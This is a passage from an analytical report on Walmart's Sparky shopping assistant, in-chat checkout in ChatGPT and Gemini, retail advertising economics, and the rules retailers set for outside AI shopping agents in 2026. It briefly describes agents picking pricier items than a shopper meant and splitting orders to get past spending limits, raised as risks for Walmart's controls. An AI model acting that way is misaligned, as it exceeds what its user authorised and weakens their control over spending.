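Guggina told investors in February that when people use Sparky, "it drives them to build bigger baskets." *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* (Best, 2026) also attributes the November figure to Sparky. But Walmart compared people who chose to use Sparky with people who did not, and the two groups may already have shopped differently.

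Suppose Walmart's customers place only two kinds of order, a $120 weekly shop and a $60 top-up, and Sparky has no effect on either. People doing a weekly shop have more use for an assistant that plans meals and fills a cart, so they are likelier to open it:

- Of 100 orders by Sparky users, 75 are weekly shops and 25 are top-ups. The average is $105.
- Of 100 orders by everyone else, 25 are weekly shops and 75 are top-ups. The average is $75.

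The users' orders are 40% larger, exactly the gap Walmart reported, and Sparky has not sold a single extra item.

Walmart's comparison of members with non-members has the same problem. Rainey said in August that members spend about four times as much as non-members, and cited this as evidence that membership brings additional sales. Membership surely explains some of the gap, but a family that already spends $200 a week at Walmart also gains more from free delivery, so it is more likely to join. If members also use Sparky more, part of Sparky's 40% may reflect a difference between members and non-members.

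Walmart's sales growth gives a rough check on the 35% figure. If Sparky made orders 35% larger, and half of US online orders came from its users, online sales would be 17.5% higher than without it. Walmart's US online sales had already been growing by more than 20% a year since early 2024, before Sparky existed. An extra 17.5% should have visibly sped up that growth, but it slipped from 27% to 23% while use of Sparky rose. Either Sparky's users placed far fewer than half of the orders, which is likely, or the effect was much smaller than 35%, or both.

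A randomized test would settle most of this. Walmart could show the Sparky button to one million randomly chosen app users, hide it from another million, and add up what each group spent over three months in the app, on the website and in stores. If the people with the button spent an average of $412 each and the others spent $400, the estimated effect of offering Sparky would be an extra $12 a person, or 3%, with a margin of error.

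That average includes people who had the button but didn't use it. If 30% of the group used Sparky and the button had no effect on the rest, the average effect per user was $12 ÷ 0.3, or $40. For people who would otherwise have spent $500, that is an 8% increase. Such an increase would be excellent for a shopping assistant, but Walmart could still truthfully report that users' orders were 40% larger than other people's.

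The test should also count orders and delivery costs, because an assistant that persuades people to combine their orders could raise profit without raising sales, since fewer deliveries cost less. In Walmart's *Q1 FY '27 Buyside Investor Call* (2026), Rainey admitted that Walmart had delivered one customer's order of 1,500 pool noodles in 1,500 boxes.

### What Walmart earns from an online order

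Walmart makes money on an online order from the goods, from membership and delivery fees, and from brands and sellers that pay to advertise. On the same call in May, Rainey said e-commerce was approaching break-even, counting membership fees but not advertising, data sales or services for marketplace sellers. Those three businesses therefore supplied nearly all of the profit.

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Walmart took in $6.4 billion from advertising, up 46%, and more than $4.3 billion in membership fees. Together these came to about 1.5% of its sales of more than $700 billion, but they produced nearly a third of operating income in the final quarter. Rainey said that Walmart could easily double its advertising revenue relative to the value of the goods it sold before it matched the best in the industry.

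A rough calculation shows what this means for a sale inside ChatGPT. Walmart's online sales that year were a little over $150 billion, so advertising brought in about 4.3 cents per dollar, or $2.56 on a $60 order. (This is somewhat too high, because the total includes ads on televisions made by Vizio, which Walmart owns.) Walmart's commission to OpenAI is not public, but the 4% that Shopify merchants faced would be $2.40. If the goods, delivery and membership fees roughly cancel out, the order leaves Walmart with:

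| Route | Advertising | Commission | Left for Walmart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart's own website | $2.56 | none | $2.56 |
| Instant Checkout | none | $2.40 | –$2.40 |
| Sparky in ChatGPT, no commission | up to $2.56 | none | up to $2.56 |
| Sparky in ChatGPT, 4% commission | up to $2.56 | $2.40 | up to $0.16 |

An order that moved from Walmart's website to Instant Checkout would therefore have cost Walmart about $5. It is unclear whether Walmart pays OpenAI for orders that shoppers complete with Sparky, and the table shows how much difference a payment would make.

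An order that Walmart would not otherwise have received is more profitable than the table suggests, because the warehouses, vans and software already exist. The analyst interviewing Rainey cited an incremental margin of 12% for Walmart's US e-commerce, meaning each extra dollar of sales added about 12 cents of profit, or $7.20 on $60. After subtracting $2.56 of advertising and $2.40 of commission, Walmart would still have about $2.24. Walmart can therefore afford a commission on additional sales, but paying one on sales it would have made anyway is very expensive.

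Membership fees are at less immediate risk than advertising revenue, because members have already paid for the year, wherever they start their next order. But they may not renew if they spent that year buying through a chatbot that didn't apply their benefits. Instant Checkout didn't apply them, a problem that linked accounts should largely fix.

### Would advertising survive?

In March, Simeon Gutman, a retail analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked how advertising would work when people shopped through agents. Danker replied that Walmart could advertise wherever it chose which products to show and in what order. But he said the ads had to be relevant, because if Sparky promoted products unrelated to what the customer wanted, nobody would buy them, and advertisers who pay for sales would get nothing. He concluded that the interests of the customer, the brand and Walmart were aligned, both in the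 app and in ChatGPT.

Gutman then raised the harder case, which Danker called "robotic commerce," where software makes the purchase and no human looks at the options. Danker thought advertising would survive even this, because something still has to decide which products come up and in what order. According to Walmart's transcript, he said the process would take account of advertisers' needs "in exactly the same way." He also said people would only trust such an agent if it made decisions similar to their own.

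These two claims don't fit together very well. A butter brand advertises to win some shoppers who would otherwise buy another butter. If the agent reliably buys what the shopper would have chosen unprompted, the brand has no reason to pay for the ad, but if the ad changes the choice, the agent is no longer doing quite what the shopper wanted. An ad can still affect the purchase without going against the shopper's wishes when two butters are equally good or the shopper has never heard of the better one, but this leaves less room for advertising than a page of search results that a person scrolls through.

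Automatic reordering makes the problem worse because rival brands would lose the chance to advertise before each repeat purchase. Danker hoped to automate household "chores" and doubted that anyone needs to choose the same butter for the eighth week in a row. The brand already in the cart might pay to stay there, but only if Walmart threatened to replace it. People mostly buy groceries and household supplies in Walmart's app, so this could affect a large part of the business. Danker expected people to keep choosing clothes, cosmetics and furniture themselves because they enjoy it, so advertising for those products should be less affected.

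The argument is also weaker inside ChatGPT than in Walmart's app, because ChatGPT picks the first product. In the earlier example, Walmart could sell an ad for the $2 roll of tape but could not influence which $24 shower head the shopper saw first. A shower head maker would want to influence that choice, and if OpenAI sold it the chance, some of Walmart's advertising income could go to OpenAI instead.

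Furner was more cautious than Danker. When Gutman asked him a similar question in February, he answered, "I think we're all learning as we go." Walmart's global advertising revenue rose 37% in the quarter to January, 37% in the quarter to April and 38% in the quarter to July. But people still found most items through the search box, so this growth mostly shows that ordinary search advertising was doing well.

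### Who chooses the retailer

Gutman also asked whether shopping through ChatGPT was simply disintermediation. "I would argue it's intermediation," Danker replied. He meant that Walmart would keep its relationship with the customer because Sparky would take over after the tap.

This answers the complaint that Instant Checkout had reduced Walmart to a supplier that received an order and shipped it, but not the worry about what happens before a shopper taps on a Walmart product. If 100 purchases that used to start in Walmart's app now start in ChatGPT, and 70 of them lead to a tap on a Walmart product, Sparky can make those 70 orders larger but cannot affect the other 30. Walmart would need 30 purchases from people who used to shop elsewhere to break even. It might get them, given the new customers that Danker said ChatGPT was bringing in, but the outcome would depend on a system that Walmart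 does not run.

Danker acknowledged that the chatbots would have "a choice to make across a whole bunch of different retailers," but he still expected Walmart to "win on our merits." He argued that a chatbot company has the same interests as the customer because it will lose users if its chatbot recommends bad shops. This is true up to a point, but the company can favor a shop that pays it a commission over one that is slightly better, and few users will notice.

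Walmart's physical locations may be its best defense. Rainey said in May that it had 5,000 delivery points within 10 miles of 90% of Americans, and the stores handle about 80% of its US online orders. OpenAI cannot deliver milk in half an hour without a company like Walmart. That gives Walmart bargaining power in groceries, but much less in vitamins or phone chargers, which many retailers can mail.

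### How AI agents pick products

Danker's argument depends on chatbots recognizing the better offer, and researchers have begun to test whether AI agents do. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) and had agents based on several leading models shop in it. They randomly changed each product's position on the page, price, rating, number of reviews and labels.

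The agents responded to price, ratings and reviews in roughly the way people do, though some models were far more sensitive than others. Factors that don't make a product better also affected their choices. All of them favored the top row of the page, but different models favored different columns. They were more likely to buy a product if the store endorsed it and less likely to if it was labeled "sponsored".

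The result for sponsored products fits poorly with Danker's account of robotic commerce. An agent shopping for a customer could see that a brand had paid for its place and penalize the product for it. Walmart could still sell the top position, which the agents favored, but it would have to know which position a given model favored. Sellers could also influence the agents directly. In the same study, some sellers gained a substantially larger share of sales through small changes to a product's description, written to suit the agents.

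*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and other Microsoft researchers, simulated a market with 100 customers and 300 businesses. Agents acting for the customers searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' own agents, and accepted an offer. The best models came close to the best possible deals when the search returned the right businesses, but did much worse as the market grew. All of the models tended to take the first offer they received, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as better quality did.

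"Fast" here refers to how quickly a business's software answers, not how soon the goods arrive. Half a billion items and low prices help a retailer little if the customer's agent has already accepted another seller's offer. Walmart could respond by making Sparky answer quickly, which would be much easier than building another warehouse but would do nothing for the customer.

Both studies are of limited help in predicting how ChatGPT will answer a question about shower heads, because they used simulated markets and models that have since been replaced, and because in ChatGPT a person still looks at the suggestions before tapping one. The differences that Allouah and colleagues found between models may matter more to Walmart than any one preference, because they mean that a chatbot company could shift sales between retailers just by updating its model.

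## March to autumn 2026: what OpenAI and other retailers did about checkout

Like Walmart, most of the large retailers known to have worked with ChatGPT in 2026 let the chatbot show their products but kept payment on their own systems. Few followed Walmart in putting a whole shopping assistant in the chat. Gap went further and let people buy its clothes inside Gemini, while Amazon tried to keep outside agents off its site. Many small shops found that Google had switched on AI checkout for them.

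### Product search without the "Buy" button

OpenAI focused on helping people choose products. From March 24, ChatGPT users could browse products by picture, upload a photo to find similar items, and compare prices, reviews and features side by side. These features needed better product data than Instant Checkout often had, and retailers now used ACP to supply it, directly or through companies they already worked with, such as Salesforce and Stripe. OpenAI said Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair had already connected. It planned to add local availability and delivery estimates.

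Shopify's merchants didn't have to do anything, because ChatGPT already received their products through Shopify's shared catalog. When a shopper picked a product, the merchant's own store opened in a browser inside ChatGPT. The merchant kept its own pages, cart and suggestions, and the shopper could close the store and go back to the conversation.

In November OpenAI added tools for businesses that were unlikely to build an app. Its Business Hub lets a verified company manage its ChatGPT profile, including its catalog, prices and availability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative*. Another tool, Business Agents, answers questions about a company's products and was at first available only to some US online businesses. It gives a small shop some of what Sparky gives Walmart, but doesn't include a cart or checkout.

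### Advertising in place of commissions

OpenAI also lost its commission when it closed Instant Checkout. Altman had once preferred that kind of fee to advertising, but by September 2026 OpenAI was selling ads. Nichols (2026) reported in *Shopify becomes OpenAI's first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration* that Shopify was the first e-commerce partner for these ads, and that merchants could connect their stores and advertise inside ChatGPT in the United States.

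Ads can bring in money even when the shopper buys nothing. A 4% commission on a $60 order is $2.40. If about 3.3% of visits to a shop end in an order, the average that Kaiser and Schulze found, it takes about 30 clicks to produce one. OpenAI would therefore earn the same $2.40 by charging eight cents a click, and it would not need to run a checkout or persuade anyone to pay in the chat. (The eight cents is only a break-even point. ChatGPT's real ad prices may be quite different.)

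It also means that a shower head maker can now spend part of its advertising budget in ChatGPT instead of in Walmart's app.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI returned to payments on November 13 with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet works through "dots," OpenAI's agents that carry out tasks for a user. Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's payments products, told CNBC that the wallet was "the next step" after product discovery, as quoted in Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

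If someone asks an agent to buy a vacuum cleaner filter, for example, the agent prepares the order. The user reviews the items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. The shop can process the token much like any other card payment, and neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card number. The shop still sets the price and handles delivery and returns. OpenAI takes no cut for now, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026).

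Instant Checkout required each retailer to connect its systems to ChatGPT and accept orders from a screen OpenAI designed. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a way to pay that businesses can accept "with their existing systems." Because the agent goes to the shop, the shop's own cart and delivery rules should apply. The user approves a list of items, so an order can presumably hold more than one.

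However, an agent can complete a purchase only if the shop's website allows it. Many websites block automated visitors, and a fraud filter may reject a new card number that software has just used for the first time. OpenAI published a guide for businesses on avoiding these problems and is working with several fraud-prevention firms. Some companies block agents on purpose. United Airlines said the same week that it would stop them from booking tickets, Constantin reported.

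The Wallet is also available to only a small share of ChatGPT's users so far. It is limited to US adults on Pro, one of several paid plans, and only about 8% of ChatGPT's users paid for any plan (nearly 100 million of about 1.2 billion weekly users). Wallet users have to approve every purchase, but OpenAI expects people eventually to set limits and let the agent buy for them. Visa and OpenAI had described a similar arrangement in June, with spending caps and restrictions on merchants, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

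By late November, a ChatGPT user could pay inside a retailer's app, such as Walmart's, or have an agent pay at a shop. OpenAI had not announced a return of the old "Buy" button.

### Gap, Sephora, Target and Etsy

Gap said in March, the same week OpenAI confirmed its retreat, that people would be able to buy its products directly in Gemini and in Google's AI search, using Google's UCP. Axios called this an early test of whether shoppers would start paying in chats.

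Gap's clothes are an awkward product for such a test because they often need trying on. Hutt (2026) wrote in *Agentic Commerce for Shopify*, a guide updated in late October, that nobody had published a conversion rate for Google's checkout, and that Walmart was the only large retailer he knew of that had disclosed how in-chat buying performed. Gap's decision shows that a big retailer was willing to try after Walmart's bad experience, but no results are available to show whether the attempt worked.

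Sephora's approach was closer to Walmart's. It announced a ChatGPT app that would include its loyalty program and personalized recommendations, with checkout planned for later. Sephora seems to have considered it more urgent to recognize customers than to take their payments.

Target shared its products with ChatGPT through ACP and, according to Hutt, also backed Google's UCP. It could appear in both OpenAI's and Google's chatbots without relying on a single standard.

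Hutt lists Etsy among UCP's backers too, so its low sales through Instant Checkout did not end its interest in AI shopping. But backing a standard commits a company to much less than selling through it does.

| Seller | Where the shopper pays | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | In Walmart's own window in ChatGPT, with a similar plan for Gemini | No conversion rate since Instant Checkout |
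| Gap | In Gemini or Google's AI search | None |
| Sephora | On its own site at first, with checkout in its ChatGPT app planned | None |
| Target | In its own checkout, after ChatGPT shows the product | None |
| Etsy | In ChatGPT until Instant Checkout closed, then in its own checkout | Low in-chat sales, but useful visits |
| Shopify's merchants | On their own sites from ChatGPT, and inside Google's AI services by default for eligible US stores | Fast growth in AI orders, but no conversion rate for Google's checkout |
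| Amazon | On Amazon, or through its own assistant | More than 400 million users of the assistant, but no conversion rate |

### Shopify's defaults

By September 2026, it was clear that checkout by AI had survived its setback in March. Shopify had introduced its Agentic Storefronts, which place merchants' products in AI chats, in December 2025 (Shopify, 2025). By May 2026, those products were "automatically accessible" to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Shopify's own Shop app, according to Shopify's *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin* (2026). At that stage, shoppers could find the products in ChatGPT by default, but they still completed their purchases in the merchant's own store.

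Hutt reports that between September 18 and 22, Google turned on its native checkout by default for eligible Shopify stores based in the US and selling to customers there. Shoppers in Gemini or AI Mode, Google's conversational search, could then pay with Google Pay without opening the shop's website. Merchants learned by email that eligible products were "automatically included." They could turn the feature off and still appear in Google's results with a link.

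On September 28 Shopify also opened its own checkout to agents that work inside a shopper's web browser. PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026) attributed the news to Gil Greenberg, a Shopify product manager, who said the change applied to all eligible merchants. Agents could already search a store and fill a cart, and they could now also change the address or delivery option, apply a discount code and place the order (McSaveney, *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, 2026). The buyer must confirm the order first (Southern, *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*, 2026). Merchants had nothing to set up, and McSaveney found no way in Shopify's documentation to switch the feature off.

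Shoppers who use Google's checkout never see the merchant's store, whereas a browser agent is software that places orders for shoppers by clicking through the merchant's usual checkout.

In October Shopify added a third route, for outside shopping agents. These agents can search its catalog of more than a billion products and prepare purchases for a buyer to approve. EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* reported that shoppers don't have to sign in, though those who do can use saved addresses and Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service. Sparky's main benefits, in contrast, depend on signing in.

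All this shows that Shopify and Google expect people to buy through AI. It is weaker evidence of what merchants want, because merchants who have never looked at their settings count as taking part. A default setting shared eligible stores' products with Meta on the day its AI shopping channel opened, according to *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* (Manic, 2026). The share of merchants who opted out would be better evidence.

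Shopify also has less to lose than Walmart. It sells software and services to shops, so it can make money from an order wherever the shopper places it. When shoppers order outside Walmart's own site or app, Walmart loses advertising revenue and a chance to sell them more items.

First-quarter figures cited by Hutt show some signs of demand. AI traffic to Shopify stores had grown about eightfold and orders from AI nearly thirteenfold. If both figures cover the same shops and the same kind of purchase, orders per visit rose about 1.6-fold (13 ÷ 8). That would fit the rising conversion that Kaiser and Schulze saw a year earlier. But orders placed inside a chat don't add a website visit, so they would raise the ratio even if website visitors were no more likely to buy. The figures also predate Google's September change.

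Merchants may also have trouble judging the new checkout. Hutt warns that when someone buys inside Gemini, the shop's product page never loads, so browser-based analytics miss the sale. A shop with 40 orders, ten of them from Gemini, might see only 30 in its web analytics and conclude that AI checkout had produced no sales.

### Amazon keeps outside agents out

Amazon also wants people to shop by talking to an assistant, but only its own. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Alexa for Shopping, which combined Alexa and the older Rufus, had more than 400 million users in a year. Like Walmart's figure for Sparky, that total may include many people who tried it once. *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November Amazon began letting invited US customers reorder, track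 prices and buy by text message. Buying by text is very similar to in-chat checkout, so Amazon evidently doesn't think chat is a bad place to sell things.

Amazon was much less friendly to other companies' agents. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and of refusing to stop. In March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from buying on Amazon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026). About a week later an appeals court put that order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

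The appeals court threw out the order on August 4, holding that Amazon was unlikely to win under the main federal anti-hacking law or a similar California law, as the lawyers Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) explain. The federal law punishes someone who accesses a computer without permission, so the court had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The requests came from the shopper's own browser, and the court treated the assistant as a tool the shopper was using, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The case continues in the lower court.

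Amazon also blocked Muse, an assistant Meta launched in September that can make purchases with the user's permission. Amazon had asked Meta to leave its store out of the service, but Meta refused. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. When Muse tried to shop on Amazon, a pop-up said it was not authorized. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

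Amazon based the block on its conditions of use. Websites usually turn away automated visitors with a file called robots.txt, which lists by name the programs that should stay out, but Muse's requests carried no name to list. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, adds that Amazon could no longer use the anti-hacking law after the Perplexity ruling. That may go too far, because the court's reasoning about Comet depended on the requests coming from the shopper's computer. TechSpot describes Muse as running on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so its requests to Amazon probably come from Meta's computers, and a judge could well see Muse differently.

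Security is a reasonable concern when software signs in with a customer's password, although Meta said that Muse's AI never sees the password. Advertising is probably another reason, since it brought Amazon $68 billion in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, compared with less than 1% for Walmart. In the Perplexity case, Amazon argued that AI traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent ad views before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Amazon also runs the world's largest online store, so it has less need than Walmart for the new customers a chatbot might bring.

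In October, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said outside shopping agents were "not great" (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*). In mid-November he said Amazon might still admit them if they gave customers a good experience, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. Walmart and Amazon both want their own assistants to handle purchases. They disagree mainly about whether it is worth reaching customers through another company's assistant.

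### Who might do better with in-chat checkout

Walmart's large baskets made it an unusually poor fit for a checkout that sold one product at a time. A simple ratio shows how much the basket matters. For a checkout in the chat to bring in as much money as a link shown to the same number of people, it needs:

required conversion, relative to the link = average click-out order ÷ average in-chat order

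If Walmart's click-out orders averaged $60 and its in-chat orders $20, the chat would have to convert three times as well as the link just to match its sales. A candle maker whose customers nearly always buy one $40 candle needs only to match the link's conversion rate. (These prices are invented.)

Google's native checkout doesn't support local delivery or pickup, according to Hutt. That limit doesn't affect a shop that mails every order, but Walmart could hardly accept it for groceries.

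A trusted payment service may also help small shops more than it helps Walmart. Most Americans know Walmart, and many have a card saved there, so paying through ChatGPT gave them little extra reassurance. Someone who has never heard of the candle maker may be happier to use Google Pay than to type a card number into its website. A familiar payment service could also save them from having to create an account, another common reason for abandoning carts in Baymard's survey. PayPal makes a similar argument for its checkout inside Perplexity, where people can buy from participating merchants without leaving the chat.

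Hutt thinks agents do best with products people compare on stated facts, such as supplements, cables, filters and parts for a specific model, and worse with clothes, which have to fit, and furniture, which has to suit a room. This is one adviser's judgment, and he earns commissions from Shopify, but it is consistent with Walmart's pilot, in which vitamins and protein sold best.

Still, a chatbot can struggle to sell a product that it can easily recommend. Walmart's whole selection converted badly, and as far as outsiders know, that included supplements. Etsy's in-chat sales were also low, perhaps because people want a good look at handmade items such as bowls before they buy them. The most promising case for in-chat checkout is probably a specialist shop that mails standard parts, such as the vacuum cleaner filter, to people who have no account there.

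In a December 2025 Forrester survey, 35% of Gen Z adults online in the US and 32% of millennials had searched for products in ChatGPT in the past month. The share was 23% among Gen X and below 10% among older generations. A shop that sells mostly to retirees can probably ignore shopping in ChatGPT for now.

Hutt advises merchants to leave Google's checkout on and compare its orders with click-through orders for 60 days. That comparison would have the same weakness as Walmart's, because different kinds of shoppers may choose each route. A merchant could do better by switching the checkout on and off in alternate weeks and comparing total orders. A small shop would need to run this test for longer, because if it usually gets 200 orders a week, a difference of ten between one week and the next could easily be chance.

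## October to December 2026: Sparky and AI shopping in the holiday season

Walmart designed Sparky's window in ChatGPT for a person who taps a product and then pays for it. By autumn 2026, technology companies were releasing agents that could do both. In September, Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched dots. On October 21, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, which works in the background across a user's apps and can buy things online with the user's approval, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). The same day, Walmart announced how agents like these could shop at Walmart and Sam's Club.

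### Rules for outside agents

Some agents were already shopping at Walmart by signing in with the customer's own details and clicking through the website. Walmart saw two problems with this, as Rijo (2026), in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*, explains. Customers could not tell from their order history which purchases the agent had made, and agents could get stuck on pages designed for people. Walmart's solution has three parts:

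- Agent Profiles give each agent its own profile within the customer's account, with its own permissions and order history.
- The Walmart Agent Gateway lets an agent exchange messages directly with Walmart's systems instead of clicking through web pages. It uses the Model Context Protocol, the same standard behind ChatGPT's apps.
- The terms for AI agents say what agents may do at Walmart and Sam's Club. Walmart will block agents that break them.

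Suppose a customer asks Muse to buy a board game, batteries and a roll of wrapping paper, which cost $45 together (the prices in this section's examples are invented). Before Muse can place the order, Meta needs access to the Gateway. Only invited companies and developers can use the early version, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* names ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse as examples of assistants the Gateway is meant for.

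The first time Muse shops through the Gateway, Walmart automatically creates a profile for it. The customer links the profile by signing in to Walmart. Walmart can then distinguish Muse's requests from the customer's and from those of any other agent the customer uses.

By default, Walmart asks the customer to approve every order, but the customer can instead set a spending limit within which Muse can order alone. Walmart gives $50, $100 and $200 as examples. With a $50 limit, Muse could place the $45 order while the customer was at work, though EconoTimes reports that Walmart may still ask for confirmation.

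Muse can search for products, fill a cart, place the order and track the delivery, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). It cannot see the customer's card number or switch to another card. It gets the same prices a person would. The order appears under Muse's profile, and the customer can cut off Muse's access at any time.

### What the controls leave open

Walmart can enforce some of its terms automatically, for example by refusing any request to change the payment method. It will have more trouble enforcing the rule that agents "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends," which Sunil (2026) quotes from The Verge in *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*. Walmart receives the order but probably not the conversation that led to it. If someone asks for a cheap stand mixer and the agent picks one for $189, the order is within a $200 limit and looks normal. Requiring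 the customer's approval by default is therefore the stronger protection, because the customer knows what they meant by "cheap."

Rijo points out that Walmart also does not say whether the spending limit applies to each order, each day or each month. A $100 limit per order would allow an agent that placed one order a day to spend $3,000 in 30 days, while a monthly limit would stop it at $100. An agent could also get around a limit per order, perhaps unintentionally, by splitting a $180 basket into two orders.

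Walmart compares a profile to adding someone as a cardholder on a credit card. The comparison works for limits but less well for mistakes, because a relative, unlike an agent, can pay the money back after buying the wrong thing. Customers can use Walmart's normal returns process if an agent gets an order wrong, though a refund is little help if the wrong toy arrives on December 24. They may have few other options, since Huxiu warns that a bank may treat the purchase as one the customer authorized.

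Walmart promises to limit what agents learn about customers. If someone usually buys sourdough, Walmart will help the agent find that bread without sharing the rest of the customer's shopping history. But the agent still learns about the sourdough, and by also asking for the customer's usual milk, diapers and cold medicine, it could reconstruct a good part of that history. The terms allow agents only the information they need for the task, so Walmart would have to notice when an agent was asking for more.

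### Why Walmart let them in

Walmart has less chance to suggest products and show ads when orders come through the Gateway than when they come through Sparky. An outside agent may read a list of results and order from it without anyone looking at the screen, much like what Danker called "robotic commerce" in March. Walmart still chooses which products the Gateway returns, but ads may work poorly on agents.

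Walmart could instead have blocked agents, as Amazon did, but their users might then have gone to other stores. Muse alone had more than 10 million downloads by late October, according to an estimate in The Straits Times, although it was available only in the United States and Canada. Agents that sign in as the customer are also hard to detect, but a gateway that works better than the website gives their developers a reason to identify them.

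Home Depot has a similar policy. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, will admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for. The company was discussing with Meta how Muse should do this.

In a PYMNTS survey, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made by agents. In a separate PYMNTS report, only 15% had product data ready for agents to read. It is unclear whether Walmart pays anything for orders through its Gateway.

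The Gateway probably contributed little to Walmart's holiday sales. Only invited developers could use it, and Walmart expected to launch Agent Profiles in late November, just as the busiest shopping days began. Walmart discussed agents with investors when it reported quarterly results on November 19. PYMNTS's *Walmart Pairs Membership Growth With an AI Agent Push* (2026) noted at the time that Walmart+ members visit its e-commerce site seven times as often as nonmembers. People who order that often have the most to gain from an agent that handles routine purchases, but Agent Profiles don't require a membership.

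Walmart said that shopping with an agent "won't be for everyone." David Bellinger of Mizuho, who had praised the OpenAI agreement a year earlier, called purchases by agents "experimental." But he thought support from top managers was "making this into a real thing," KSL reported.

### From a handwritten list to a cart

Walmart also gave Sparky new functions for people who wanted to do their own holiday shopping. The most useful is probably turning a digital or handwritten shopping list into a full cart. *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays* (Silberstein, 2026) gives a child's note to Santa as an example of such a list.

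Sparky can also use images to help with problems such as removing a stain, or to find products that recreate an outfit. Danker had used a stain as an example of a question for a chatbot, and Walmart now offers the same help in its own app. Sparky can write a recipe and add the ingredients to a cart, or suggest healthier ingredients for a favorite dish. In stores, it can help customers locate products. These functions were available to US customers by November 5, and Walmart was bringing Sparky to Canada and Mexico, with support for French and Spanish.

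A list-to-cart tool has to read each line, match it to a product Walmart sells, and choose a particular size and brand. Small errors add up quickly over a long list. If Sparky got each item right 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of a perfect 20-item cart would be:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

Nearly two-thirds of such carts would need at least one correction. But the average cart would contain only one mistake, and fixing that is much quicker than searching for 20 products.

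The brand is often the hardest choice because many lists don't name one. Someone who writes "milk, bread, wrapping paper" expects Sparky to choose the right milk. Sparky could pick what the customer usually buys, as Walmart promises to do for outside agents. That would work for milk, but probably not for wrapping paper, which most people buy once a year, or for a child's first scooter. For those, Sparky would need another basis, such as price, ratings, delivery time or what other customers chose.

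Brands would have good reason to pay for that choice, because a shopper who photographs a list may accept whatever is in the cart instead of looking through ten kinds of wrapping paper and ignoring the sponsored one. It is unclear whether Walmart lets advertisers influence these carts. The American Bazaar had already reported accusations in September that Amazon's and Walmart's shopping chatbots were suppressing products made in the United States.

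The new functions could also widen the gap in basket size between Sparky users and other customers without increasing sales, because someone who photographs a list of 20 items was already planning a large order.

### Are shoppers from AI assistants likelier to buy?

Walmart found that shoppers who arrived through AI shopping agents were more likely to buy, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Sees Higher Conversion Rates From AI Shoppers* (December 8, 2026). Many had already made up their minds before they arrived. Walmart saw this as a chance to gain market share.

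This may seem to contradict Danker's statement in March that products sold inside ChatGPT converted at a third of the rate of those sold by click-out. But the two findings concern different groups of people. Danker compared two ways of buying a product that ChatGPT had shown, while the December finding compares shoppers who came through AI with Walmart's other shoppers. Invented numbers show how both can be true:

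| Group | People or visits | Purchases | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a "Buy" button in ChatGPT | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Saw a link to Walmart in ChatGPT | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| Followed that link to Walmart's site | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Came to Walmart's site another way | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3% |

The "Buy" button converts a third as well as the link, and visitors from ChatGPT are twice as likely to buy as other visitors. Most of the 10,000 people who saw the link lost interest before they reached Walmart. The 1,000 who followed it were the most interested in the product, so their higher purchase rate is unsurprising.

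Comparing products in a chat can raise the conversion rate on Walmart's site without increasing sales. Suppose 100 people want a coffee maker and 30 of them buy one from Walmart. If each person visits Walmart's site five times while comparing models, the conversion rate is 30 ÷ 500, or 6%. If they compare the models in ChatGPT and visit Walmart's site only twice each, the same 30 sales produce a rate of 30 ÷ 200, or 15%.

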